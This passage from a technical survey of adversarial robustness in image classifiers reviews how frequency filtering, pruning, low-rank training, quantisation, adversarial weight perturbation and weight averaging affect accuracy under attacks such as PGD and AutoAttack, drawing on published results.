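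A direct test is to remove the high frequencies from adversarial images. *Frequency Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022), also by Huang, Tao and colleagues, did this for two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The filter keeps a square of low frequencies, and the bandwidth is the width of that square, out of 32. The attack is 20-step PGD, and accuracies are in per cent.

| Bandwidth | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, PGD | Adversarially trained, clean | Adversarially trained, PGD |
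|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 92.92 | 2.17 | 80.50 | 52.10 |
| 24 | 90.75 | 23.15 | 80.17 | 52.22 |
| 20 | 80.70 | 39.25 | 79.27 | 52.54 |
| 16 | 50.72 | 32.15 | 77.40 | 52.52 |

Narrowing the bandwidth from 28 to 16 removes about two thirds of the remaining frequencies, but changes the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack by less than half a percentage point. The perturbations that fool this network must therefore be mostly low-frequency, since filtering out mainly high-frequency ones should have raised its accuracy much more.

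The ordinary network's large apparent gain from filtering, to 39.25% accuracy under attack at a bandwidth of 20, was measured with an attack that did not account for the filter. The filter was applied only to finished adversarial images. An attacker who knew about it could search among low-frequency perturbations from the start. Finished perturbations can also be fragile. In the team's ResNet-20 experiment, even the mildest filter, with a bandwidth of 28, raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 39.78% to 61.06%. That attack looks for the smallest change that succeeds, so almost any later alteration to the image can undo it.

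The same paper proposes a penalty on the difference between the Fourier transforms of the logits for clean and attacked images. A list of ten logits has no spatial layout and the order of the classes is arbitrary, so this penalty has little to do with spatial frequency. For a WideResNet-34-10 with adversarial training and averaged weights, the penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.25% to 54.35%, but lowered clean accuracy from 86.17% to 81.09%. Accuracy under 20-step PGD rose by 4.9 points, more than twice the gain under AutoAttack.

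Huang and colleagues also argue that adversarially trained networks have lower clean accuracy because they make little use of high frequencies. They note that their robust network's clean accuracy, about 80%, matches the ordinary network's accuracy on images filtered to a bandwidth of 20. However, the ordinary network had never trained on filtered images, so part of its drop in accuracy comes from their being unfamiliar. Yin and colleagues trained a network with the filter in place. With a bandwidth of only 15, it reached 92.35% on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 96.26% for an ordinary network and 87.25% for an adversarially trained one. Removing the high frequencies therefore lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, less than half of the 9.0 points lost with adversarial training.

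## Pruning, low-rank weights and quantisation

Engineers compress networks to save memory and computing time. Mild pruning can also make a network somewhat more robust, but other kinds of compression make it easier to attack, sometimes with hardly any change in its clean accuracy. Some researchers have hoped that compression would improve robustness because a network with fewer active weights seems to give an attacker fewer paths from the pixels to the logits.

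### Three ways to compress a layer

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, and the share of weights that are zero is called the sparsity. Unstructured pruning removes single weights, usually the smallest. Structured pruning removes whole filters or neurons, which are rows of the weight matrix. At the same sparsity, structured pruning usually loses more accuracy than unstructured pruning, but it leaves a smaller matrix that runs faster on ordinary hardware. After pruning, most methods fine-tune the network by training the remaining weights a little longer.

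Low-rank approximation writes a matrix W as the sum σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … and keeps only the terms with the largest singular values σᵢ. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million entries, but 50 such terms can be stored as about 100,000 numbers.

Quantisation stores each weight at low precision, for example with 8 bits instead of 32. Eight bits give 256 levels. If these are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, rounding changes each weight by at most 0.004.

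### Sparsity in linear classifiers and small networks

An attack of size ε can lower a linear classifier's margin by ε‖w‖₁ in ℓ∞ and by ε‖w‖₂ in ℓ2. The weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0, 0, 0) both have an ℓ2 norm of 1, so an ℓ2 attack lowers both margins equally. Their ℓ1 norms are 2 and 1, so an ℓ∞ attack lowers the sparse classifier's margin by half as much. The sparse classifier is therefore more robust in ℓ∞ only if its original margin is more than half the dense classifier's. If all four pixels are equally informative, its margin is exactly half, so it is equally robust in ℓ∞ and half as robust in ℓ2.

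Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, tested pruning on MNIST by repeatedly removing the smallest third of the remaining weights and retraining. The sparser linear classifiers kept more accuracy under FGSM at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, but they did slightly worse in ℓ2. For a classifier that separates 1s from 7s, the average ℓ2 distance that DeepFool, a minimum-distance attack, needed to change the prediction fell from 2.010 to 2.001 after the first round of pruning.

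Networks with hidden layers became more robust in both norms as Guo and colleagues pruned them, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, but only up to a point. Beyond it robustness fell, sometimes well before clean accuracy did. They also tested two heavily pruned MNIST networks from earlier work:

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy under FGSM | Average DeepFool distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | None | 26.6% | 1.39 |
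| LeNet-300-100 | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 | None | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

Their theory explains the early gains better than the later losses. They prove that an upper bound on the network's local Lipschitz constant falls, on average, as sparsity rises. The proof assumes that pruning removes weights at random and leaves the others unchanged, but real pruning removes the smallest weights, and retraining lets the rest grow. None of the networks was adversarially trained, and AutoAttack did not exist yet, so part of the gain could be gradient masking.

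A more recent experiment made only the first step of the calculation sparse. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the pixels with a smaller number of weighted sums that preserve as much of the variation between images as possible. Sparse PCA forces most of the weights in each sum to zero. In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) fed the output of each method into the same small network. On MNIST, sparse PCA kept about 39 of the 784 weights in each sum (5%). If the weights in a sum form a vector of length 1 and the nonzero weights are equal, their absolute values add up to 28 when all 784 are nonzero, but only 6.2 when 39 are. An ℓ∞ attacker can then move the sparse sum less than a quarter as far.

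The results fit this calculation. At nearly equal clean accuracy, the network with ordinary PCA fell below 80% accuracy under FGSM at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, while the one with sparse PCA stayed above 95%. The advantage was smaller in ℓ2. Steunou and colleagues argue that the zeros tighten the ℓ2 bound too, but their definitions don't support this. The rows of ordinary PCA have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so its spectral norm is exactly 1. Sparse rows also have length 1, so their matrix cannot have a smaller norm. The comparison also lacks a network without PCA, and the only other task was telling greyscale aeroplanes from frogs. They did not use AutoAttack, and sparse PCA had only a slight advantage under Square Attack.

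### Concentrated weights create sensitive directions

In structured compression, a few rows or singular values account for most of a weight matrix's size. Barsbey and colleagues studied the effect of this concentration when the matrix's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, stays fixed. A matrix with Frobenius norm 2 has a spectral norm (its largest singular value) of 1 if its size is spread equally over four singular values, but 2 if only one singular value is nonzero. An attacker who finds the direction corresponding to that single value gets twice the effect from a perturbation of the same size.

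The ℓ∞ norm, the largest row sum of absolute weights, depends on where the zeros are, as four matrices with Frobenius norm 2 show:

| Matrix with 4 rows and 4 columns | ℓ∞ norm | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 1 |
| Every entry 0.5 or −0.5, rows at right angles | 2 | 1 |
| A single entry of 2, 0 elsewhere | 2 | 2 |
| One row of 1s, 0 elsewhere | 4 | 2 |

Putting zeros in each row lowers the ℓ∞ norm from 2 to 1 but does not change the spectral norm. Moving all the weight into one full row doubles both norms.

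Barsbey and colleagues prove more generally that if an h by h matrix has k nonzero singular values, all equal, its spectral norm lies between ‖W‖_F/√k and (√h/k)‖W‖_F, where ‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm. Both bounds are 1 in the example with four nonzero singular values, and they rise to 2 and 4 in the example with one. The lower bound is stronger evidence that the norm rises, because the upper bound can rise without the norm rising. A network with a larger norm is not necessarily less robust, because the margin grows along with the norm if the sensitive direction also separates the classes well.

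Their experiments suggest that the margin doesn't grow enough. They trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, penalised the sum of its singular values to concentrate them, and rescaled the weights at every step to keep the Frobenius norm fixed. As the penalty increased, accuracy under attack fell steeply. The perturbations lined up with the dominant singular directions and, relative to the image's contribution, changed the hidden layer's output more.

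They then repeated the test with convolutional networks and transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They used group lasso, a penalty that pushes whole rows towards zero, to concentrate the weights in a few rows, and built layers from low-rank factors to concentrate the singular values. Most results are curves, but the table gives exact accuracies, in per cent, for two pretrained transformers fine-tuned with a row penalty. The attack was PGD with an automatic step size, like the one in AutoAttack, with a default ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 for fine-tuned networks.

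| Penalty strength | ViT on CIFAR-10, clean | ViT, attacked | Swin on SVHN, clean | Swin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0 | 38.3 | 88.9 | 38.4 |
| 0.005 | 92.1 | 36.9 | 88.7 | 35.7 |
| 0.01 | 89.3 | 21.9 | 88.0 | 32.6 |
| 0.05 | 87.3 | 12.3 | 88.1 | 15.5 |
| 0.1 | 82.9 | 11.1 | 87.5 | 8.3 |

The penalty reduced the Swin transformer's accuracy under attack by 30.1 points but its clean accuracy by only 1.4 points, so it would have seemed harmless to someone who checked only clean accuracy.

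Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack at the full budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, but the networks with more concentrated weights still did worse. The weakness also carried over to new tasks. Barsbey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with the row penalty, froze it and trained a new last layer for CIFAR-10. The stronger the penalty, the less robust the new classifier was.

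Concentrating the weights also made networks vulnerable to universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on many pictures. Enlarging all the weights without concentrating them made networks easier to attack one picture at a time, but not with a universal perturbation. A universal perturbation needs a direction to which the network is sensitive for most pictures, and a dominant row or singular value provides one.

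Most of these networks were easy to compress but had not been compressed. Barsbey and colleagues did remove filters from adversarially trained ResNet-18s. The network trained without the row penalty was better at first but deteriorated faster as filters were removed. After heavy pruning, the network trained with the penalty had higher accuracy, both clean and under attack, but it never matched the unpruned network trained without the penalty.

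### HYDRA: choosing weights by the robust loss

The smallest weights are not necessarily the least important for robustness. HYDRA, from Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, therefore searches for the weights to keep with the loss of adversarial training:

min over m of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ ⊙ m, x + δ, y) ].

Here m is a mask with a 0 or 1 for every weight and at most k ones, and θ ⊙ m is the network after the mask has removed the weights marked 0. Gradient descent can't adjust zeros and ones directly, so the method works with scores:

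1. Train the full network adversarially.
2. Give every weight a score proportional to its value.
3. Train the scores for 20 epochs with the weights fixed. Each forward pass uses only the k weights whose scores are largest in size, but the gradient updates all the scores.
4. Remove the other weights permanently and fine-tune the rest with adversarial training.

The starting scores matter a great deal. With random scores, the result was worse than removing the smallest weights at 90% and 95% sparsity, and only slightly better at 99%. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under 50-step PGD at 8/255, in per cent, for VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The unpruned network has 82.7% clean accuracy and 51.9% under PGD.

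| Weights removed | Smallest weights | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78.8 / 47.7 | 80.5 / 49.5 |
| 95% | 76.7 / 45.2 | 78.9 / 48.7 |
| 99% | 63.2 / 34.1 | 73.2 / 41.7 |

HYDRA loses less accuracy than the simpler rule, but it still lowers accuracy on both clean and attacked images. The loss is larger on ImageNet, where removing 95% of a ResNet-50's weights lowered clean accuracy from 60.2% to 47.1% and accuracy under PGD at 4/255 from 32.0% to 21.4%.

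Some networks did improve, and one of the gains was in certified accuracy, which gradient masking cannot inflate. For a convolutional network trained for certification on CIFAR-10, removing 90% of the weights with HYDRA raised clean accuracy from 58.0% to 59.1% and certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 from 45.5% to 47.0%. Removing the smallest weights instead gave 46.9% certified accuracy, so the gain came from the sparsity rather than from HYDRA's search.

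Sehwag and colleagues also applied the search to a VGG16 with ordinary training, which had 95.0% clean accuracy and 0% under PGD. Removing half of its weights, without retraining the rest, raised its accuracy under PGD to 43.5%, compared with 51.9% for an adversarially trained VGG16. The search is itself a form of adversarial training, since it uses the adversarial loss to choose which weights to keep, though it doesn't adjust their values. It is therefore hard to credit the robustness to sparsity alone.

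### Pruned networks under AutoAttack

Most papers on robust pruning relied on PGD to measure robustness. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) surveyed 26 methods in *Adversarial Pruning* and found AutoAttack results for only nine. They retested the 11 methods whose software they could run. Where the original papers had given only PGD results, accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.7 to 6.4 percentage points lower than the published PGD figures. Some of these comparisons are between networks with slightly different sparsities.

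The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. HARP learns how many weights to remove from each layer and which ones. RADMM alternates between robust training and pulling the weights towards a sparse version. PwoA fine-tunes the pruned network to imitate the unpruned one, without using adversarial examples.

| Method | Unpruned | 90% of weights removed | 99% of weights removed | 90% removed as whole filters |
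|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 81.30 / 49.48 | 83.38 / 45.40 | 83.11 / 45.50 | 77.88 / 41.59 |
| HYDRA | 79.28 / 46.92 | 76.74 / 43.34 | 72.21 / 38.80 | – |
| RADMM | 79.06 / 44.42 | 80.54 / 43.68 | 71.17 / 37.21 | 70.53 / 37.30 |
| PwoA | 81.30 / 49.48 | 83.29 / 45.35 | 76.33 / 28.95 | 76.41 / 28.56 |

Every pruned network in the table is less robust than its unpruned version. HARP keeps only 1% of the weights, yet retains 45.50% accuracy under AutoAttack and raises clean accuracy by 1.8 points. This is impressive compression, but it weakens the defence, because robust accuracy falls by 4 points. On VGG16, HYDRA was the only one of these methods to improve robustness on CIFAR-10, from 42.78% to 43.81% at 90% sparsity. Some networks also improved on SVHN, but Piras and colleagues had trouble training several methods on that dataset and drew their conclusions mainly from CIFAR-10.

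How the pruned weights are divided among the layers matters about as much as the rule for choosing them. On a ResNet-18 pruned to 99% sparsity, removing the smallest weights at the same rate in every layer left 30.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. A formula that takes little compute and sets a different rate for each layer raised this to 36.98%. That beat five of the ten purpose-built methods, although Piras and colleagues could not fully reproduce two of those five. Among the three best methods, HARP was the most robust to small perturbations and HYDRA to large ones.

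### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the papers studied different kinds of sparsity. Guo and colleagues removed single weights, and Steunou and colleagues put zeros within each row, which can lower the ℓ∞ norm. Barsbey and colleagues concentrated the weight in a few rows, which raises it. In one of their experiments, an additional penalty on single weights offset the harm from concentrated rows under ℓ∞ attacks, but not the harm from concentrated singular values under ℓ2 attacks. The ℓ2 result is what the table of small matrices would suggest.

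The total size of the weights also affects robustness. Barsbey and colleagues held it fixed or used a penalty that ignores it, but ordinary pruning and group lasso shrink the weights too. As the ordinary group lasso penalty increased, a ResNet-18 first became slightly more robust and then less robust, probably because smaller norms helped until the harm from concentration outweighed the benefit.

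Mild pruning mostly removes weights the network does not need. When HYDRA removed 90% of a WideResNet-28-10's weights, the network lost 0.3 points of accuracy under PGD, while a narrower network lost several times as much. Once pruning removes useful weights, the margins shrink too. Feng and colleagues (2025), cited by Barsbey and colleagues, found that moderate sparsity helped but extreme sparsity made a network's singular values very unequal.

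These explanations suggest some remedies. Barsbey and colleagues penalised differences between the norms of each layer's largest filters. They also chose how many filters to remove from each layer based on the share of the total norm that would be lost. Together, these changes improved clean and robust accuracy after pruning. They also found that HARP's networks have smaller ℓ∞ layer norms than uniformly pruned networks, although HARP doesn't explicitly limit those norms.

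### Low-rank training with a limited condition number

Low-rank networks can also have very unequal singular values. In *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*, Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023) trained LeNet-5 on MNIST with three low-rank methods that removed 80% of the parameters. They tracked each layer's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest nonzero singular value, which grew moderately in the full network but enormously in the low-rank ones. They attribute this to some singular values growing very large to make up for the missing weights.

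The condition number limits how much a layer can enlarge a perturbation relative to the signal. For example, the matrix diag(3, 0.1) has a condition number of 30. It turns the input (0, 1) into (0, 0.1) and the perturbation (0.05, 0) into (0.15, 0). The perturbation grows from 5% of the input's size to 150% of the output's, a thirtyfold increase.

Savostianova and colleagues keep this ratio, the condition number, small by training the factors of W = USVᵀ directly. U and V each have r columns, which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. S is a small r by r matrix with the same nonzero singular values as W. Each training step updates U and V, restores the right angles between their columns, updates S, and then adjusts S so that its singular values lie within a narrow band. This adjustment takes little computation because S is small. If the band runs from 0.9 to 1.1, the condition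 number cannot exceed about 1.22. They report that networks trained this way matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on clean images and under attack.

The condition number ignores scale, so a low value does not by itself limit how much a layer amplifies a perturbation. The matrix diag(3, 3) has the ideal condition number of 1, yet it triples every perturbation. The centre of the band of singular values therefore matters as well as its width. For convolutions, the method limits the singular values of the reshaped kernel, which can differ from those of the layer itself.

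### Rounding weights and rounding activations

In their one direct measurement, Sehwag and colleagues found that rounding the weights had little effect on robustness. Storing HYDRA's pruned networks at 8 bits per weight lowered both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack by less than half a percentage point, even with 99% of the weights removed. It also cut memory use by a further factor of four. Barsbey and colleagues suggest combining moderate pruning with quantisation instead of pruning as far as possible.

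Rounding the activations, the numbers that pass between layers, can erase a small perturbation, but it can also enlarge one. Suppose a layer rounds its outputs to multiples of 0.1. If a perturbation changes an output from 0.51 to 0.53, both values round to 0.5 and the perturbation disappears. But if it changes an output from 0.54 to 0.56, the values round to 0.5 and 0.6, so a change of 0.02 becomes one of 0.1.

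Rounding does not shrink the perturbation on average. If the outputs are spread evenly between the rounding levels, a change of 0.02 crosses a rounding boundary one time in five, and rounding then enlarges it to 0.1. The average change is still 0.02, but the root-mean-square change, which determines the ℓ2 length, more than doubles to 0.045. An attacker can do better than average by targeting outputs close to a boundary.

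This problem gets worse in deeper networks. If each layer makes a change 50% larger, a change of 0.02 exceeds the rounding step of 0.1 after four layers, and rounding can no longer remove it. In 2019 Lin, Gan and Han proposed defensive quantisation to prevent this growth. It adds a training penalty, like the one in Parseval networks, that keeps each layer's Lipschitz constant small, so a perturbation is more likely to stay below the rounding step. The protection therefore depends at least as much on limiting the Lipschitz constants as on rounding.

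Networks with quantised activations need careful testing because rounding masks the gradient. A fair attack replaces the rounding step with a linear function when computing the gradient, much as Athalye and colleagues did for thermometer encoding. Square Attack provides a further check because it does not use gradients.

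## Perturbing and averaging weights during adversarial training

If adversarial training runs too long, robust accuracy on new images falls, even while accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Some methods counter this by shifting the weights slightly before computing each gradient, and others by averaging the weights over many steps. Both kinds produce an ordinary network that needs no extra computation to classify an image.

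### Robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tested the network throughout training. After 100 of the 200 epochs, they divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten. Accuracy on test images attacked with 10-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly afterwards and then fell to 48.6%, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. The table gives test accuracies, in per cent, at the most robust point of training and at the end.

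| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | PGD, peak | PGD, end | Clean, peak | Clean, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 63.0 | 49.5 |

Clean accuracy rose slightly on three of the four datasets, so it can't be used to detect falling robustness. The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means setting aside 1,000 training images, attacking them after every epoch, and keeping the weights that were most accurate on the attacked images. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this gave 53.1% accuracy under PGD on the test images, compared with 53.3% when Rice and colleagues used the test images to choose the best epoch.

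Early stopping also changed the ranking of methods. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 56.8%, about the same as the 56.6% reported for TRADES. Much of the apparent progress since 2017 therefore came from stopping training at a good time. Weight decay and two ways of altering the training images did not clearly improve on early stopping. Larger networks were more robust but still overfitted. The only substantial improvement came from adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, which raised the best accuracy for ResNet-18 to 59.8%.

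Catastrophic overfitting is a separate problem that affects training with one-step attacks such as FGSM. The same three researchers named it in *Fast is better than free* (2020), where accuracy under PGD suddenly dropped to 0%, even on the training images. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), a ResNet-18 collapsed around epoch 13, just as its accuracy under FGSM jumped. The paper describes the problem as overfitting to a weak attack and reports that a one-step version of DeepFool causes it too.

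Attacking a few training images with PGD reveals catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting, which appears only on new images. Robust overfitting can also occur without catastrophic overfitting. When Rice and colleagues trained with a smaller FGSM step, the network did not collapse, but its accuracy under PGD still fell from 46.3% to 40.2% by the end of training. Lin nevertheless argues that both problems, and ordinary overfitting, happen because the network memorises certain training patterns too strongly.

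### Adversarial weight perturbation

In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), Wu and colleagues proposed attacking the weights as well as the images during training. Their method, AWP, adds a second maximum to the formula for adversarial training,

min over w of max over v of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(w + v, x + δ, y) ],

where w stands for the weights and v for a temporary change to them. For every layer l, the change must satisfy ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖. With γ = 0.005, a layer whose weights have a total length of 20 can move by at most 0.1. The limit is relative because ReLU networks with differently scaled layers can be equivalent, and a fixed limit would treat them differently.

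Each training step has four parts:

1. Attack the images in the batch with 10 steps of PGD, using the current weights.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on these attacked images with respect to the weights, and move each layer's weights in the direction that raises the loss, up to the limit.
3. Compute the gradient again at the shifted weights w + v.
4. Subtract v to restore the original weights, and update them with the gradient from part 3.

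The image attack perturbs each picture separately, whereas v is chosen to raise the average loss of the whole batch. At the bottom of a narrow valley in the loss, the gradient is zero at the original weights but not at the shifted ones, so training tends to leave narrow valleys and settle in wide ones. In practice, one weight step per batch was enough, and it increased training time by about 8% because the PGD attack already takes most of the computation.

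On CIFAR-10, AWP raised a ResNet-18's peak accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.79% to 55.39% and its final accuracy from 44.44% to 54.73%. AWP therefore removed most of the decline from robust overfitting. The next table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, in per cent, for larger networks on CIFAR-10. MART is a variant of adversarial training that emphasizes misclassified images, and RST adds extra images with machine-generated labels.

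| Training method | Network | Without AWP | With AWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.07 / 52.60 | 85.57 / 54.04 |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.65 / 53.08 | 85.36 / 56.17 |
| MART | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.17 / 51.10 | 84.43 / 54.23 |
| Pretraining on other images | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.89 / 54.92 | 88.33 / 57.39 |
| RST | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69 / 59.53 | 88.25 / 60.05 |

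AWP improves robust accuracy in every row, by 0.5 to 3.1 points, and raises clean accuracy in three of the five. The smallest gain in robust accuracy is for RST, whose extra images already reduce overfitting. Wu and colleagues chose the best epoch separately for each attack using the test images, so all these figures are slightly too high, but this applies equally with and without AWP.

### Is flatness the cause?

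Wu and colleagues designed AWP to make the loss flat, meaning that small changes to the weights hardly raise it. To measure flatness, they moved the weights in random directions and attacked the images again at each point. During adversarial training, the loss stayed flat until robust accuracy peaked at epoch 103, then became sharper as the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images widened. By the end of training, a ResNet-18 resisted PGD on 84% of training images but only 43% of test images. Across different training methods, flatter networks also had smaller gaps.

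A network can have a small gap without being highly robust. The network with early stopping had the flattest loss and the smallest gap in the comparison, but not the highest robust accuracy, because it was less robust on the training images. Random weight perturbations are further evidence that a flat loss is not enough. They flattened the loss as much as AWP did only when they were as large as the weights, and test robustness then fell.

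*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) concludes that AWP helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting. As the perturbation grew, the best robust accuracy improved slightly, then dropped significantly, which the paper attributes to the network using too much of its capacity to resist weight changes. The overfitting explanation fits the ResNet-18 results above, where AWP added 10.3 points at the end of training but only 2.6 at the peak.

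The theoretical argument for flatness is weak. Wu and colleagues cite a bound on the error of a network with randomly perturbed weights. One term in the bound depends on the size of the weights relative to the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of α times the length of the weight vector in every direction, this term contains 1/(2α²), not 1/(2α) as they write. With 50,000 training images and α = 0.005, the term is about 2.5. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing at that noise level.

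More recent evidence has not settled the question. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned images, for ImageNet. Their method, GRACE, perturbs the weights more freely in layers where the loss is sharper. It reached 22.4% accuracy under PGD at 4/255. A method that mixes original and fine-tuned weights, and whose loss was about twice as sharp, scored 0%. But GRACE also trains on attacked images, which alone could explain the difference. An experiment that changed only the flatness would be more informative, but none of these papers includes one.

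### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, θ′, and updates it after each training step,

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ,

where θ stands for the current weights and τ is a number just below 1. This exponential moving average gives recent weights the most influence. With τ = 0.999, the influence of any past weights halves every 693 steps, or about seven epochs of CIFAR-10 in batches of 512. A related method, stochastic weight averaging, saves the weights at intervals late in training and gives each saved copy equal influence. Some papers use its name for the moving average too, including *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2022), which gives 0.995 as a common value for τ.

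Averaging adds little computation because it needs no extra attacks or gradients. It takes one multiplication and addition per weight at each step and enough memory for the second copy, and the network used for classification is no larger than before. The averaged network needs new batch normalisation statistics, because those of the original network do not match its weights. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found that an averaged network with outdated statistics did no better than guessing.

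Averaging weights has a benefit similar to that of an ensemble, because logits vary almost linearly with small changes in the weights, and so averaging the weights has nearly the same effect as averaging the predictions of many networks. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average*, point out that a real ensemble would multiply the already high computing time of adversarial training. It would also force a choice between perturbations designed for each member, which are not the best ones against the ensemble, and perturbations designed for the ensemble, which train the members less well.

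The gains from averaging can be large. In the benchmark results that Pan cites, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 44.33% to 50.49% on CIFAR-10 and from 21.44% to 26.90% on CIFAR-100. Training used multi-step PGD on both datasets. The benchmark selected the best epoch on held-out images, so these gains are in addition to any from early stopping.

Averaging does not eliminate robust overfitting. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found that the averaged network also deteriorates late in training, because overfitted weights gradually replace the earlier ones in the average. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) warns that the benefit of averaging may depend strongly on τ and on the epoch when averaging starts.

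Rebuffi and colleagues reasoned that averaging weights should work best when successive versions of the network are equally accurate but make different mistakes. To get this, they used CutMix, which replaces part of each training image with part of another. CutMix alone barely raised peak robustness, but it prevented the decline after the peak. Combined with averaging, it raised a WideResNet-28-10's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.06 points over averaging with ordinary random crops. The attack used to measure this combined two parts of AutoAttack with another strong method. Their best network reached 60.07% robust accuracy at 8/255 without extra data, 2.93 points above the previous record.

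Weight averaging also helped when Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 extra images and robust overfitting disappeared. Averaging must therefore do more than prevent overfitting, and the ensemble effect is a plausible explanation for the additional benefit.

### S2O and correlated weights

*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026), short for second-order statistics optimization, adds a penalty instead of moving or averaging the weights. The method starts from a bound on robust error that treats the weights as random variables. Earlier bounds of this type assumed that the weights vary independently. Jin and colleagues allow correlations and find that the bound is tighter when the correlations are weak.

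The full correlation matrix of a layer is too large to use. For a layer with about 1,000 neurons, the related matrix of second derivatives would already fill several terabytes. Jin and colleagues therefore simplify the problem in several steps:

- They estimate the correlations from the inverse of the second-derivative matrix.
- They approximate that inverse as a combination of two much smaller matrices, one of which depends only on the layer's inputs.
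- They keep only this matrix, rescale it so that its diagonal entries are 1, and penalise the sum of its squared entries.
- They do this only for the last layer, once for clean images and once for attacked ones.

Suppose the last layer has two inputs with a correlation of 0.8. The rescaled inverse then has 1s on the diagonal and −0.8 elsewhere, so the penalty is 1 + 1 + 0.64 + 0.64 = 3.28. If the inputs become uncorrelated, the penalty falls to 2. S2O therefore discourages the network from passing redundant information to its last layer. This penalty differs greatly from the original bound, which covers the weights of every layer, so the case for S2O depends on experiments.

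With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, S2O raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 82.41% to 83.65% and its accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 from 52.77% to 55.11%. It also lengthened each epoch from 309 to 368 seconds. The results under AutoAttack are less favourable, as the accuracies (in per cent) for different penalty strengths show.

| Penalty strength | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
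| 0 | 82.41 | 52.77 | 47.1 |
| 0.05 | 83.22 | 53.82 | 48.5 |
| 0.1 | 83.65 | 55.11 | 48.3 |
| 0.2 | 83.43 | 54.59 | 47.8 |
| 0.3 | 82.89 | 54.24 | 46.5 |
| 0.4 | 82.54 | 52.92 | 46.7 |

The penalty strength that gives the highest accuracy under PGD improves it by 2.3 points, but improves accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.2. At a strength of 0.3, accuracy under PGD is still 1.5 points higher than without the penalty, while accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.6 points lower. Some of the apparent robustness therefore comes from making PGD less effective.

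Adding S2O to TRADES and AWP on a WideResNet-34-10 had the same effect. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 59.67% to 61.12% under PGD but fell from 56.2% to 55.9% under AutoAttack, while clean accuracy rose from 84.99% to 86.01%. The results on CIFAR-100 were better, with clean accuracy rising from 60.27% to 64.17% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 28.5% to 29.9%. S2O may therefore be more useful for recovering clean accuracy than for adding robustness.

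Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned a published WideResNet-28-10 with S2O and a million generated images. Clean accuracy rose from 88.61% to 88.93%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 61.0% to 61.4%. They did not compare the result with a network fine-tuned for the same five epochs without S2O, so this small gain may not be due to the S2O penalty.

### Catastrophic overfitting as weight drift

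To track catastrophic overfitting, Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255 and saved both the current weights and their moving average every 100 batches. In three runs, the overfitting set in between epochs 19 and 21. Between two saved versions, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The network with averaged weights stayed at 44–46% under PGD throughout.

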